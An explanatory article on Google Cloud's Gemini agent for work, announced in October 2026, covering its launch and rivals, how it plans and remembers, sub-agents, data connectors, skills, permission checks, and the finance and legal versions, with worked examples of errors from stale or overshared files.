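# Google's Gemini agent for work

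## What Google announced on 8 October 2026

The Gemini agent is an AI product for office work. Google Cloud, the division of Google that sells computing services and software to organisations, announced it on 8 October 2026 at Gemini at Work, an annual company event. Thomas Kurian, the division's chief executive, gave the keynote. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026), the written version of the keynote, describes "a single, universal agent for work" that answers questions, handles knowledge work, creates images and other media, and writes and runs code.

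The agent works inside Google Workspace, the company's office suite, which includes Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides, Sheets, Chat and Calendar. According to Kurian, it has the same memory, skills and controls in each of these programs. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and knowledge for one kind of task. Kurian also announced skills for data analysis, meant to let ordinary business users ask questions about company data in plain language, and a set of tools and connectors (links to other software) for financial services and legal teams.

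An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot also runs on a language model, but it returns an answer and leaves the next step to the person who asked. Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, illustrates the difference with an employee preparing for an important meeting. Without an agent, the employee searches the emails, finds the right documents in Drive, checks the latest figures in Sheets and puts the briefing together, perhaps with a chatbot summarising a long thread on the way. With one, the employee asks for the briefing and the agent does the searching, checking and assembling. (This is Sood's illustration of the idea, and it does not come from a trial of the product.)

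Kurian's slogan for this was "You give it objectives, not instructions", according to *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* (Dotson, 2026). He said that for a customer to delegate an outcome and come back to finished work, the agent has to connect to "your personal workflows, your systems of record, and your enterprise controls". Systems of record are the databases in which a company keeps its official data, such as customer accounts or orders. An agent that cannot open the calendar or the customer database can only give an employee instructions, which is roughly what a chatbot already did.

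Li (2026) reported in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’* that customers reach the agent through the app for Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's paid AI product for organisations, and through Workspace and other companies' services. Those services include Slack and Microsoft 365. Dotson also lists a command line, the text-only interface that programmers use.

### The products that came before it

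Google had been selling parts of this for a year. When Kurian launched Gemini Enterprise on 9 October 2025, he wrote in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (2025) that the first wave of AI had been "stuck in silos" and could not coordinate complex work across a whole organisation. In the 2026 keynote, Google offered a new solution to much the same problem.

In December 2025, Google launched a tool for making small agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Workspace Studio to let users build AI agents* (2025) describes how an employee with no programming knowledge can write out what an agent should do, such as sort incoming email, generate a report or track approvals, and then run it across Gmail, Docs, Drive and the rest of the suite. Each agent has one task, which somebody has to think of and describe first.

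The larger reorganisation followed in April 2026 at Cloud Next, Google Cloud's conference in Las Vegas. Google replaced Vertex AI, its platform for building, training and deploying AI models, with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a product for developers that Gerstenhaber, a vice-president of product management at Google, calls the "evolution of Vertex AI". Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* lists the older products that Google was merging into it: a builder for agents, the Agentspace product, a development kit and several separate monitoring tools. The research firm also describes an on-stage demonstration in which one request to relaunch a line of furniture led to market research, data analysis, a product strategy, generated videos, a software agent coordinated through the project tracker Jira, and a slide deck. Forrester cautions that most of the components were still in preview,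 although agent identity, the credential that marks which agent is acting, was already generally available.

By the spring of 2026, Google also had an app for employees, Gemini Enterprise, built on its new platform for developers. Google Cloud said the app had a shared workspace called Projects, where teams and agents work together, and could carry out actions in Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. In May, Google added Gemini Spark, a personal agent that completes tasks for its user across Workspace and the web.

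The new product's name is easily confused with those of other Google products. In his written keynote, Kurian calls it simply "Gemini", which is also the name of Google's language models and consumer chatbot. Hale's *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (2026) uses the plural, which makes one product sound like several. Google had also used the name "Gemini Agent" before. Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025) covers an experimental consumer feature from 18 November 2025 that browsed the web, organised schedules, managed email and made slide decks. Anyone searching for "Gemini Agent" will find both, but statements about the 2025 feature do not apply to the 2026 product.

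The Gemini agent is different from the Gemini models it uses. A model takes in text and produces text. The agent is the surrounding system, which holds the memory, opens files, starts further agents and picks a model for each job. Dotson gives the example of a simple task running on Gemini Flash, a small and quick model, while a long assignment runs on a flagship model called Argon. Some jobs can run on Claude, a model family from Google's rival Anthropic, instead of a Gemini model. The agent is also separate from Spark, which Google introduced for individual users, whereas it sells the October agent to organisations.

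### Who can use it

Sood reported that at launch Google was offering the agent only to enterprise customers in private preview, a release open to customers Google selects. Shopify, PayPal and the sports brand On were among the early testers, according to the Ukrainian report *Google привносить агентний ШІ в Gemini* (Сизов, 2026).

Reports differ on whether a consumer version will follow. Sood, writing on the day of the keynote, reported that Google had not said whether it planned one. Two days later, Сизов reported that Google would supply businesses first and consumers afterwards. Сизов cited Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that this order would let the company deal with the harder problems of security, scale and performance that come with agents this powerful. Сизов's account is probably the better guide to Google's intentions because it is more specific and attributes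 the reasoning to a named person. Neither report gives a release date for a consumer version.

Google told analysts to expect the agent to move from preview to general availability, when any customer can buy it, around the end of October or early November. Google shared less in public, and *Google lance l’agent Gemini, un agent unique pour tout le travail* (Fernandez, 2026), a post on a Paris web agency's blog, still listed both the price and the general release date as unknown on 16 October.

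There is no good evidence that the release happened on that schedule. The most promising sign is an article of 13 November, *Google Cloud lança o Gemini Agent, um agente “único e universal”* (Caparroz, 2026), whose headline uses the Portuguese for "launches". But journalists used the same verb in October for the private preview. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* appeared on the day of the keynote, and Fernandez's headline uses "lance". The summary under Caparroz's headline describes an agent that runs in the cloud, keeps working with the laptop closed and records what it does, all of which Google had already announced. That wording fits a late write-up of the October event at least as well as it fits a new release.

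As of early December 2026, the agent's last confirmed status was private preview. Google may have widened access without announcing it, but no report of general availability has appeared. Organisations that Google has not selected for the preview can still use its older products, including Workspace Studio, which has been generally available since December 2025.

### The rival launches

Google was the last of four large companies to announce an agent or a major update to an assistant within about five weeks. Microsoft updated Copilot, the AI assistant in its office suite, on 25 September. Microsoft is Google's closest competitor because both sell office suites to the same employers, often for the same workers. CBS News described the Gemini agent as part of a race among technology companies to offer virtual office assistants. Because many offices already rely on Microsoft's software, Google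 made its agent work inside Microsoft 365, so customers can try it without changing office suites.

Google began with selected companies, while OpenAI and Meta started with individuals. Pichai's remark about security and scale suggests that Google did so on purpose. Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can shop, book travel, send emails and make payments, earlier in September than OpenAI launched Dots, on the 29th. The News International's *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent for work* (2026) describes Dots as always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across apps on their own.

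### How much of it is new

Mahmoud Ramin, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thinks the Gemini agent creates no new category of product. Kurian argues that Google's approach differs from that of its competitors. LeMagIT's *Gemini Agent* (2026) supports Ramin's view, at least with regard to product descriptions. The French trade publication says these competitors do the same thing on paper, and its headline describes Google as joining the fan club of the "agentic Swiss army knife".

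Some of Google's claims are stronger than others. The one Kurian put first, that users can delegate an objective instead of a list of instructions, is the least novel. OpenAI had described Dots in nearly the same terms nine days earlier, and Google's own experimental consumer feature was planning and carrying out tasks in November 2025. A single memory that all the sub-agents share, and that works across the user's phone, laptop and Slack, is more of an engineering achievement if it works as described. Dotson nevertheless classes it as persistent execution, which he calls a common trend in the industry. The furniture demonstration in April had already focused on starting several agents from one request.

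Google's most substantial claim is that agents can join a team as coworkers, with their own identities, company email addresses and file storage. The news descriptions of Dots and Muse mention nothing similar. This is only weak evidence of a difference in design, because a two-sentence description leaves out most of what a product does. The News International describes both rivals as working for an individual user, whereas a coworker agent belongs to a team and has its own account.

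The market also had enough suppliers for the research firm IDC to compare them. On 29 October, Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google named Leader in IDC agentic AI platform report* that IDC had placed Google among the leaders in what the article calls a newly defined market for agentic AI platforms. IDC scored each supplier on short-term execution and longer-term strategy. It assessed platforms, so the ranking is not an evaluation of the October agent. eWeek's *Google Unveils New AI Agent Tools for Enterprise as Competition Heats Up*, which covered Cloud Next in the spring, judged Google slightly late with agents, as it had been with chatbots.

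Ramin seems right about the category. Google changed how much a customer has to choose and build before work starts. With Workspace Studio, an employee had to define an agent for each task, and with the Agent Platform, a developer had to build one. The October product gives both groups a general agent that creates specialised ones when a job needs them. That could matter a good deal to a company with thousands of employees and few developers, even if every component already existed elsewhere.

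After Cloud Next, Ramin's colleague Tauschek (2026), in *Google Cloud Next 2026*, summed up Google's pitch as owning everything from "chip to inbox" while its competitors supply pieces. He thought Google's agents were clearly credible by then, and that buyers still had to decide whether to take an integrated offering from one vendor. The agent makes that choice a little less stark than it was in the spring, since a customer can keep Slack and Microsoft 365 and have Claude do some of the work, though the memory, skills and controls would still sit with Google.

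## How the agent carries out an assignment

Google illustrates the agent's work with an ordinary request, which Li quotes: a manager emails an employee to ask for the latest on a project. Suppose the project is a new online shop, the email arrives on a Tuesday afternoon, and the manager wants an answer before a meeting on Thursday. (The shop and everything the agent finds out about it are hypothetical. The agent's abilities are as Google describes them.)

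### From the email to the reply

The assignment starts with the manager's email and an instruction from the employee, such as "prepare an update for Thursday". The employee can type this in Gmail or Slack, on a laptop or a phone. Farias (2026) writes in *Google Cloud apresenta o Gemini Agent* that the agent can also run "headless", without a screen of its own, so another program could start the same job. The agent might also bring up the email before the employee does, since Europa Press' *Google Cloud lanza el Agente Gemini unificado* (2026) says it proactively suggests tasks and highlights messages in the inbox.

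This first step produces a goal, but "the latest" is vague. It could mean the opening date, the spending, the unsolved problems or all of them. A clarifying sentence from the employee at this point can save the agent an hour of work on the wrong question. The employee can also tell the agent whether to send the reply itself or leave it as a draft.

The agent then turns the goal into a plan, using the request, what it has stored about the employee and the company, and the list of tools it may use. A reasonable plan would be to read the recent emails about the shop, find the project plan in Drive, check the spending in Sheets, look up the open tasks in Jira, and write one page.

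A person could check the plan before work begins. In *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force*, Google's Maryam Gholami (2026) writes that employees who design their own agents with the Agent Designer tool can already inspect, test and approve every step of a workflow before it runs. That works well when somebody has drawn up the workflow in advance. But the Gemini agent makes a new plan for each job and can change it partway through, so an employee who approves the first version has not approved whatever the agent adds later.

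Next, the agent searches the emails, files and tracker and collects what it finds. The employee can follow along and correct it, for instance by pointing out that a spreadsheet is an old copy. The agent then writes the update, which is the least novel part of the job. In September, Google (2026) described how Gemini creates formatted documents, spreadsheets and slides in the background from a prompt in Gmail or Chat and saves them to Drive. One sample prompt asks for a slide deck on "Project Zebra with the latest updates", which is nearly the manager's request.

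The last step is the reply to the manager, and Google's earlier features keep a person in control of such emails. Google's Workspace blog describes a tool that drafts an email about a project's milestones from an open document. The user then reviews the draft, adds the recipients and sends it. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026), published the day before the keynote, reported on an unreleased Gmail feature that lets users hand tasks to Gemini. Gemini asks for input when necessary and waits for confirmation before it sends an email or marks a task as completed.

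Neither Europa Press nor Sood reports whether the Gemini agent also asks before sending, though that would be natural. Kurian promises that users will come back to finished work, which could mean a draft or a reply that the manager has already read. An option to require approval before sending is probably the first setting for a company trying out the agent to look for. An employee can fix a wrong opening date in a draft in a minute, but once the email is sent, the error may end up in the Thursday slides before anyone notices.

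### Planning, acting and revising the plan

Agents built on language models generally work in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model the goal, the results so far and a list of available tools. The model requests one of these tools, for example to search Drive for "online shop plan". The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit on time or spending.

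In the shop example, the first search finds a project plan that gives 3 November as the opening date. The agent then reads the emails and finds a message from Monday in which the payment supplier asks for two more weeks. The agent's original plan had no step for this, so the model revises it and searches Jira for a new date. It finds 17 November, marked as proposed. The agent can now tell the manager in its update that the shop will probably open two weeks late and that nobody has confirmed the new date.

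A fixed script that copied the date from the project plan would have reported 3 November. Avoiding such errors is the main advantage of choosing each step only after reading the last result. It also makes the agent harder to predict, because a different first search term could have led it to a different document and a different plan. The agent might also have stopped too early, because it has no test for whether it has found "the latest on the project", as it does when it writes code and can run the program to see whether it works. It stops when the model judges that it has looked far enough.

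Companies can limit this freedom. Gholami describes agents that mix the model's own choices with "deterministic" steps, which run the same way every time. A company could require that spending figures always come from the finance department's spreadsheet, and that no email leaves the company without approval, while the model decides how to search the emails. Gholami was describing agents built in the Agent Designer in April, and Google has not confirmed that the October agent accepts such fixed steps. Still, it seems sensible to fix the source of official budget figures and let the model decide how to search an inbox, where flexibility is useful.

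### Working after the laptop closes

According to Farias, the Gemini agent runs on Google's computers and the laptop only displays its progress, so tasks that take hours or days continue after the user closes the laptop and are there when they return. Guyot (2026) reports in *Google donne une adresse e-mail et un agenda à Gemini* that Google wants to give the agent assignments lasting several days, and asks what it can really take on.

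Google had already announced long-running agents in April, when Gholami described them working for hours or days in "secure cloud sandboxes", computing environments sealed off from other systems. Her examples were reconciling a company's accounts from end to end and researching a long series of sales prospects. These jobs are much larger than a project update, but even a small job can last overnight if it has to wait for something.

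An agent might finish everything else in a job by six on Tuesday evening but still need the latest spending figures, which the finance department publishes in a spreadsheet at nine on Wednesday morning. Keeping a model running for fifteen hours to wait for the spreadsheet would be wasteful, so a well-designed system saves the state of the job and stops. The saved state has to include the goal, the plan with the finished steps marked, the results or links to them, and a note of what the agent is waiting for. When the spreadsheet appears, or at a set time, the system gives the saved state to the model, which needs no other memory of the earlier work, and continues the loop.

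*Enhancing Agent Context with Memory and State*, a third-party guide to Google's platform for developers, explains that a feature called Agent Sessions stores the state in the cloud, so a user can pause a task such as planning a marathon route and resume it without losing progress. Gerstenhaber describes the related Agent Runtime, which keeps agents running, as fast and persistent. Google has not confirmed that the Gemini agent uses either component, but the agent probably uses something similar, since Google offers it through the same family of products and promises the same behaviour.

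Resuming a job can cause two problems. First, the agent's saved notes may be out of date. If the supplier writes at eight on Wednesday morning that the delay is now three weeks, an agent that relies on its notes will still report 17 November, so it should recheck time-sensitive facts before it writes. Second, the agent may repeat an action, which is harmless when searching a folder but not when paying an invoice. If the system crashes just after the agent has sent an email but before it has recorded doing so, the saved state still lists the email as unsent, and the manager gets it twice. Engineers usually deal with this by giving every action a unique number, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

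During a long job, an agent can reach people through the Inbox in the Gemini Enterprise app, which Gholami says sorts notifications from agents into groups such as "Needs your input", "Errors" and "Completed". Designers of agents can also add checkpoints where a person reviews an action, approves it or gives advice. If the update is ready but two documents give different budgets, a question about the difference could appear on the employee's phone on Wednesday morning.

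Each checkpoint delays the job until the person answers. A question the agent asks at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning, and a job with two such questions on successive evenings would miss the Thursday meeting. Employees who have to approve every file search will also soon approve everything without looking. It therefore makes sense to require approval before actions that are hard to undo and let the agent read and draft without asking.

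### Four kinds of memory

A language model keeps nothing from one use to the next. If an agent seems to remember a colleague's name, the surrounding software has stored the name and added it to the text that the model reads. The software must also select what to include, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, less than a year of an employee's email.

People who build agents often distinguish four kinds of memory: session, semantic, procedural and episodic. The last three names come from psychology, where they refer to knowledge of facts, of how to do things and of particular past events.

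Session memory covers the current job. In the shop example, it holds the two conflicting opening dates and the fact that the agent is waiting for the spending figures. Semantic memory holds lasting facts, such as who the manager is and which spreadsheet contains the official budget. Europa Press gives an example from Google that relies on such facts, in which an employee can ask for a meeting with the usual group of regional event managers without giving names or email addresses.

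Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do a task. For example, the agent may have stored that project updates at this company fit on one page and begin with the problems. Procedural memory overlaps with the skills that employees can write and share. Episodic memory records what happened on earlier occasions. If the manager asked why last month's update left out spending, the agent can include it this time.

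The boundaries between them are loose. One complaint about missing figures is an episode, but once the agent has turned it into "always include the spending", it is a procedure. This is useful if the manager wants the figures every month. If she needed them only once, for a board meeting, the agent has turned a one-time request into a rule, and the employee may never find out why every later update includes a table of costs.

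Automatic saving makes such mistakes easier. On the developer platform, a feature called Memory Bank evaluates the exchange during an agent's turn and saves what seems useful without any action by the developer, according to *Enhancing Agent Context with Memory and State*. Europa Press reports that the Gemini agent learns continuously from interactions, goals and working relationships, which suggests a similar process, though Google has not confirmed that it is the same one. Nobody could approve every memory by hand, but when saving is automatic, a wrong memory may go unnoticed until someone reads a report that contains the error.

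An outdated memory is often harder to spot than a false one. Suppose the agent stored in June that a colleague named Tom keeps the shop's budget. Tom changed jobs in September, and his successor started a new spreadsheet. Tom's old file still opens, so the agent gets no error message and reports spending of €80,000 when the true figure is €95,000. It then saves the update to Drive. Next month's search finds the old figure in two files, which seem to confirm each other.

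The damage also depends on how widely the agent shares its memory. If all the sub-agents share it, as Dotson reports, every sub-agent that needs the budget will go to Tom's file, so having a second one check the first won't help unless the second looks somewhere else.

A memory such as "The finance department's shared folder contains the budget" will probably stay true longer than "Tom keeps the budget", and much longer than "the budget is €80,000". Storing a date and a source with each memory also helps, because the agent can then look for something newer before relying on an old entry.

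As Google describes it, the agent lets administrators see more of what it does than of what it remembers. According to Europa Press, administrators approve each agent's permissions, and the system attributes actions to the agent that took them. Such a record could show that the agent opened Tom's spreadsheet, but it might not show that a memory from June was the reason. Neither Europa Press nor Sood mentions a way for employees or administrators to view, correct or delete individual memories. Companies in the preview should ask Google whether there is one and what deletion covers, since deleting the memory about Tom would leave the wrong figure in the October update.

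### Dividing the job among sub-agents

Farias explains that for complicated work, the Gemini agent creates sub-agents, each with one task, and coordinates them in parallel and sequential stages. The sub-agents disappear when the job is done, unlike coworker agents, which stay on a team. In the shop example, one sub-agent could read the emails while others look at the project plan, the budget and Jira.

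Parts of an assignment can run at the same time if none of them needs another's results. Programmers often draw these dependencies as a graph, with a box for each task and an arrow from each task to any that must wait for it. Gerstenhaber describes a graph-based framework of this kind in Google's development kit, where developers can arrange agents in a network of sub-agents. In the example, the four searches have no arrows between them, so they can start together. Each has an arrow to the task of writing the update, which can't start until all four searches finish.

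Suppose the email search takes six minutes, the project plan four, the budget five and Jira three. Writing the update takes another four. In the parallel version, the main agent needs one minute to brief the sub-agents and two minutes to compare and combine their results. (These times are made up to show the arithmetic.)

| Stage | One agent, in sequence | Four sub-agents, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
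| Briefing the sub-agents | none | 1 minute |
| Searching | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Combining the results | none | 2 minutes |
| Writing the update | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 22 minutes | 13 minutes |

The parallel version saves nine minutes. In general, it is faster when coordination takes less time than the combined time of all the searches except the longest. Here those other searches take twelve minutes and coordination takes three. If each search took only thirty seconds, the other searches would take a minute and a half in total. Coordination would still take three minutes, so the parallel version would take seven and a half minutes, while the sequential version would take six.

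Each additional sub-agent saves less time than the last. Splitting the emails between two sub-agents would cut that search to three minutes, but the budget search would still take five, so the total would fall only from 13 minutes to 12. Parallel work also uses more computing. The agents work a combined 25 minutes in the parallel version and 22 in the sequential one, so the customer pays for more processing to get the result sooner.

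Dividing the work has another drawback that the table leaves out. When one agent worked through the sources in order, it searched Jira for a new date because of the supplier's email. A sub-agent that starts on Jira at the same time as the others doesn't have that email and may return only a list of open tasks. The main agent then has to find the conflict between the emails and the project plan and send a sub-agent back to Jira. With another three minutes for that, the parallel version takes sixteen minutes, which is still faster than the sequential one but by less than the table shows.

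The better reason to use sub-agents overnight is that each one reads only its own material, since saving nine minutes doesn't matter once the employee has gone home. A sub-agent can go through two hundred emails and return five lines, which leaves room in the main agent's context for everything else. But the main agent has to rely on those five lines, so it needs the source document and its date with each finding. If a sub-agent returns only "opens 3 November", the main agent can't tell whether that is older or newer than the supplier's message. Google's Deep Research agent, which Gholami says can work in the background for hours, already includes citations in its reports. Citations here would also let the employee check the opening date before the manager sees it.

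## How it uses company data and learns company procedures

The agent can cite a document only if it can find it, and a company's records are usually stored in many systems, each with its own access rules. Suppose a sales analyst asks the agent how much the company sold in October. The agent has to work out which system holds the sales records, confirm that she may see them, and retrieve them. It can then cite the records in its answer or use them for a task, such as filling in a report.

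Google documents the permission check and the retrieval best. According to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*, Google uses the company's sign-in system to identify who is searching and determine which documents in the results that person may see. This describes Gemini Enterprise in general, but the agent probably follows the same rules, since customers reach it through that product. It is less clear how the agent chooses a system, but the model most likely reads a short description of each connected system and picks one, as it does with other tools. The firmest promise about citations covers the versions for finance and law. According to Patience (2026), in *Google's Vertical AI Bet*, these ground every output in traceable citations.

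### Checking permissions and retrieving records

Google checks permissions using access lists that its connectors copy, along with the data, from systems such as SharePoint, Jira and ServiceNow, according to *Architecting Gemini Enterprise for regulated industries*, a post on Google Cloud's security forum. If the analyst can't open a file in SharePoint, Gemini Enterprise shouldn't retrieve or summarise it for her.

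A company can connect a data source by copying its data into a searchable index on Google's servers or by sending each query to the original system. *Gemini Enterprise*, a flowchart on Google's developer forum, describes the index as faster but searching the original system as always current. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, administrators choose between the two and decide how often to sync the data. With a nightly sync, an order entered at 10 a.m. will be missing from answers that afternoon. Copied access lists can also be out of date, so an employee who loses access to a folder might still get results from it until the next sync, unless the software checks again with the original system.

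Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources* explains that a company has to turn on access control for BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large amounts of data, and for its Cloud Storage service. Employees then get results only from data they could already open. Google Cloud adds that administrators must choose this setting when they create a data store, the container for a connected source, and can't switch it on afterwards.

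A mistake in setting up access can expose a whole table. A customer reported on Google's developer forum that a test user could read a table without having permission for it, in a thread titled *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*. Someone replied that Gemini Enterprise reads BigQuery through its own service account (an account used by software), so the test user's limits did not apply. One thread doesn't show how common the problem is, but any company can run the same test before it connects sensitive data such as salaries.

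### Connectors and MCP

Dotson lists the systems that the October agent connects to. The right-hand column shows what each type could contribute to the analyst's work.

| Type | Systems | Possible use in a sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Office software and documents | Google Workspace, Microsoft Office, Confluence | Budget, last month's report |
| Chat | Slack, Teams | A salesperson's reason for a lost order |
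| Code and issue tracking | Git, Jira | A software fault that stopped orders for a day |
| Sales and service | Salesforce, ServiceNow | Orders, customers, complaints |
| Databases | BigQuery, Databricks, Postgres, Snowflake | Deliveries, refunds, past sales |

The agent can also use files on an employee's desktop, according to Dotson.

Many of the newer connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. The owner of a system runs a small program called an MCP server, which gives the agent a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The agent sends a request in the standard format, and the server carries it out and returns the result. Each AI product and business system needs to support the standard only once, so connecting five products to twenty systems takes twenty-five implementations instead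 of up to a hundred separate links.

MCP also lets a company add systems that Google doesn't know about. AlgeriaTech's *What Google Actually Shipped in Gemini Enterprise* describes a registry in which companies can make their private internal systems available to agents. But MCP standardises only the connection, so a server can follow the protocol correctly and still return outdated prices.

### Permission to read and permission to change

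Google lists the ability to read data separately from the ability to change it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2026), the product's release notes for August, names some sources that users can only search and read, such as the payment service Stripe, and others that also support "actions". The new action for Airtable, an online database, is creating records. The actions for Supabase, a service for running databases, include pausing a project and executing SQL, the language programmers use to query and change databases.

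Permission to execute SQL is very broad. One SQL statement can add up October's orders and another can delete them, so the company has to set limits in the database itself. For a sales report, the agent needs to read Salesforce and BigQuery and write one document. The analyst may have the right to edit orders in Salesforce, but that is no reason to give the agent the same right for this job. If it finds an order with an odd date, it should report the order and leave the correction to her. (Coworker agents have permissions of their own.)

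### What a skill contains

A skill gives the agent instructions that aren't in the order data, such as how this company writes its sales report. In Gemini Enterprise, a skill is a package built around a text file named SKILL.md, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*. The file starts with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions of up to 500,000 characters. The package can also contain reference documents, templates and small programs for steps that should run the same way every time.

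Employees can call up a skill by name, and Gemini Enterprise also selects skills automatically by comparing each skill's description with the request. If a skill for the monthly sales report is described only as "helps with sales", Gemini might apply the report's rules when somebody just wants a list of customers. A more specific description, such as "Use for the monthly sales report to the board", makes this much less likely.

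The analyst's skill could contain these instructions:

1. Take all orders that customers signed during the month from Salesforce.
2. Subtract refunds, using the refunds table in BigQuery.
3. Compare the total with the budget in Sheets.
4. Write one page, starting with any region more than 10% below budget.

She might not have to write this herself, because Dotson reports that users can ask the agent to turn a task into a reusable template. She could work through September's report with the agent, make any corrections, and then have it save the procedure. As with the agent's memory, a one-time correction could become a permanent rule. For example, she may have meant "leave out the Lisbon order" only for September, but the template could apply it to later reports too.

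As of early November, Google Cloud's documentation for the released product listed two limitations that don't fit the October announcement: skills could not be used with agents, and creating a skill in plain language did not draw on the conversation or on connectors. The analyst would have had to describe her procedure from scratch. Most likely, the documentation covers the generally available assistant, while the new functions are still in private preview. A company that wants them should ask to see a finished task turned into a skill, then run that skill on another month's data.

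### How a skill reaches colleagues

According to Dotson, the agent comes with a global library of skills, and employees can publish their own to a shared company registry. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* explains that skills are off by default in Gemini Enterprise. An administrator can turn them on, allow sharing, and decide whether each request to share needs approval. Once sharing is allowed, a skill's owner can give colleagues a read-only version by entering their email addresses.

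Approval is useful, but an IT administrator may not know whether step 1 is the right way to count sales, so the finance department should review that step.

Companies can also end up with skills in several places. Employees can make them in Workspace Studio for use throughout Workspace, as Google Workspace's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace* describes. Developers have a separate Skill Registry. Everyone with the ordinary user role has full access to that registry, and viewers can only read it, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*, a developer guide with the same title as the one for employees. If the October registry brings all of these together, companies will be able to find every copy of a procedure that needs changing more easily.

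### When the procedure changes and the skill does not

Suppose the finance department announces by email that, from 1 October, the company will count a sale when it delivers the goods instead of when the customer signs. Nobody edits the skill to reflect the change.

Customers sign orders worth €500,000 in October, but the company won't deliver €120,000 of that until November. It also delivers €70,000 of goods that month that customers ordered in September. With no refunds, the correct figure for October is €500,000 − €120,000 + €70,000 = €450,000. The agent follows step 1 and reports €500,000, which is 11% too high.

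The report looks correct because it has the usual format, the addition is right, and every citation leads to a real order that a customer signed in October. To catch the error, a reader has to know that the rule changed. If ten regional teams use the same skill, all ten reports will contain the same kind of error, so comparing them won't help much.

The agent might find the finance department's email and point out the conflict. Or it might treat the skill as the company's official procedure and the email as background, which would be a reasonable way to interpret a skill that an administrator has approved. A company shouldn't rely on the model to resolve the conflict.

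Once somebody notices a problem with a skill, an administrator can suspend it. Colleagues can still see the skill but can't use it while the owner updates and tests it. Copies are harder to fix. Google Workspace's *Allow people to share skills externally* explains that a person who receives a Workspace Studio skill by link gets a copy with the owner's setup, including text, email addresses and links to files. Sharing doesn't change who can open those files. But correcting the original probably won't correct the copy, so an outside accountant could keep using the old rule for months.

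The skill would be better without the rule. Step 1 could instead direct the agent to the finance department's current definition of a sale, so that finance has only one document to update. The optional fields in SKILL.md can also list the skill's version and its author, so colleagues know whom to ask.

### Skills for data analysis

The analyst can also use the new data analysis skills to answer questions that no saved report covers, such as which products have lost the most sales since the summer. Kurian says technical teams can use them too, and promises useful answers in minutes. To answer a question from a database, an agent generally has to translate it into SQL, run the query and explain the result.

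The analyst's problem returns when a question is translated into SQL. "Sales" could mean signed orders or delivered goods, and the database will run either query without an error message. An employee who can't read SQL sees only the answer. *Enabling the agentic enterprise* (Thomas, 2026) describes a partner's product, the Alteryx agent, in which analysts define trusted datasets and business users ask questions about them. This takes more preparation than giving an agent the whole database, but it means someone decides what "sales" means before employees start asking questions.

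### The versions for finance and law

On 25 August Google launched previews of Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services and Gemini Enterprise for Legal. Kurian (2026) argues in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* that financial services work requires both a capable model and deep integration into trusted financial systems.

The finance version has a Financial Research agent that Google builds and manages, with more than 50 skills. Google's product page, *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services*, lists tasks it can help with, such as credit research and mapping who ultimately owns a company. The data comes from specialist suppliers. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise for Financial Services* (2026) records that FactSet's MCP connection went live on the launch date. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) supplies prices, company fundamentals, news and forecasts through its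 own MCP connection. Markets Media describes these as licensed sources, so a bank should check which subscriptions it needs.

Patience reports that the research agent shows confidence scores, its methods and auditable snapshots of the data. A snapshot lets an auditor repeat a calculation after prices have moved. A confidence score is less useful until somebody has tested whether, for example, about nine in ten answers scored at 90% are right. Patience leaves open whether the scores and citations will satisfy banks' compliance teams.

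For lawyers, Google relies more on other companies' agents, because law firms differ in how they work. UC Today describes the legal version as a plugin inside the main Gemini Enterprise application. Its skills include drafting briefs and checking citations, according to the launch announcement published by Weil, one of the law firms that helped shape the product. The plugin connects to iManage and NetDocuments, two systems law firms use to store documents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *iManage links governed legal data to Gemini Enterprise* that the iManage connection lets lawyers query case files, precedents and internal expertise without leaving Google's workspace.

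A law firm that advises two competing companies may need an ethical wall, a barrier that keeps the lawyers for one client away from the other's files. Google told Verdict that its connectors inherit existing permissions and ethical walls. Patience thinks this addresses the real obstacle to using agents in such firms, but he wants to see it work under regulatory scrutiny outside a controlled preview.

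Some of the connectors are more limited than the list suggests. ComplexDiscovery found that Relativity's connector handles administrative work while the substantive analysis stays in Relativity's own product, that Everlaw's was in private beta, and that the Thomson Reuters connector leads to HighQ, not to the legal database Westlaw. A firm that sees "Thomson Reuters" on the list could easily assume it can search Westlaw. ComplexDiscovery also found that Google had given three different descriptions of the legal skills but had not published a catalogue of what was available.

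Patience also argues that Google needs only a model close to the best, because the value of these products lies in their connectors, skills and controls. The sales report partly supports this. A stronger model with the same outdated skill could still have reported €500,000, although it might have been more likely to notice the email.

### Files that are wrong or too widely shared

The agent depends on the files the company already has, even if every connector works and every permission check is correct. This dependence is the main weakness of the design, and Google can't fix it for its customers.

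The agent's permission check tests whether an employee can open a file, but it can't detect that the file was shared by mistake. For example, a personnel manager might have shared a spreadsheet of salaries with the whole company in 2022, when she meant to share it with her department. It could go unnoticed for four years because nobody searched for it, until an employee asks the agent what people in his role usually earn. The agent would find the spreadsheet, confirm that he may open it, and give him his colleagues' salaries. The permission check would have worked as Google describes.

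Files can also contradict each other. If Drive contains three price lists, the agent can't safely assume the newest is correct, because it may be a draft for next year. An employee who has worked at the company for a while knows to ask the pricing team. The agent could show all three lists with their dates, which is better than confidently giving one price, but a user in a hurry may prefer a single answer.

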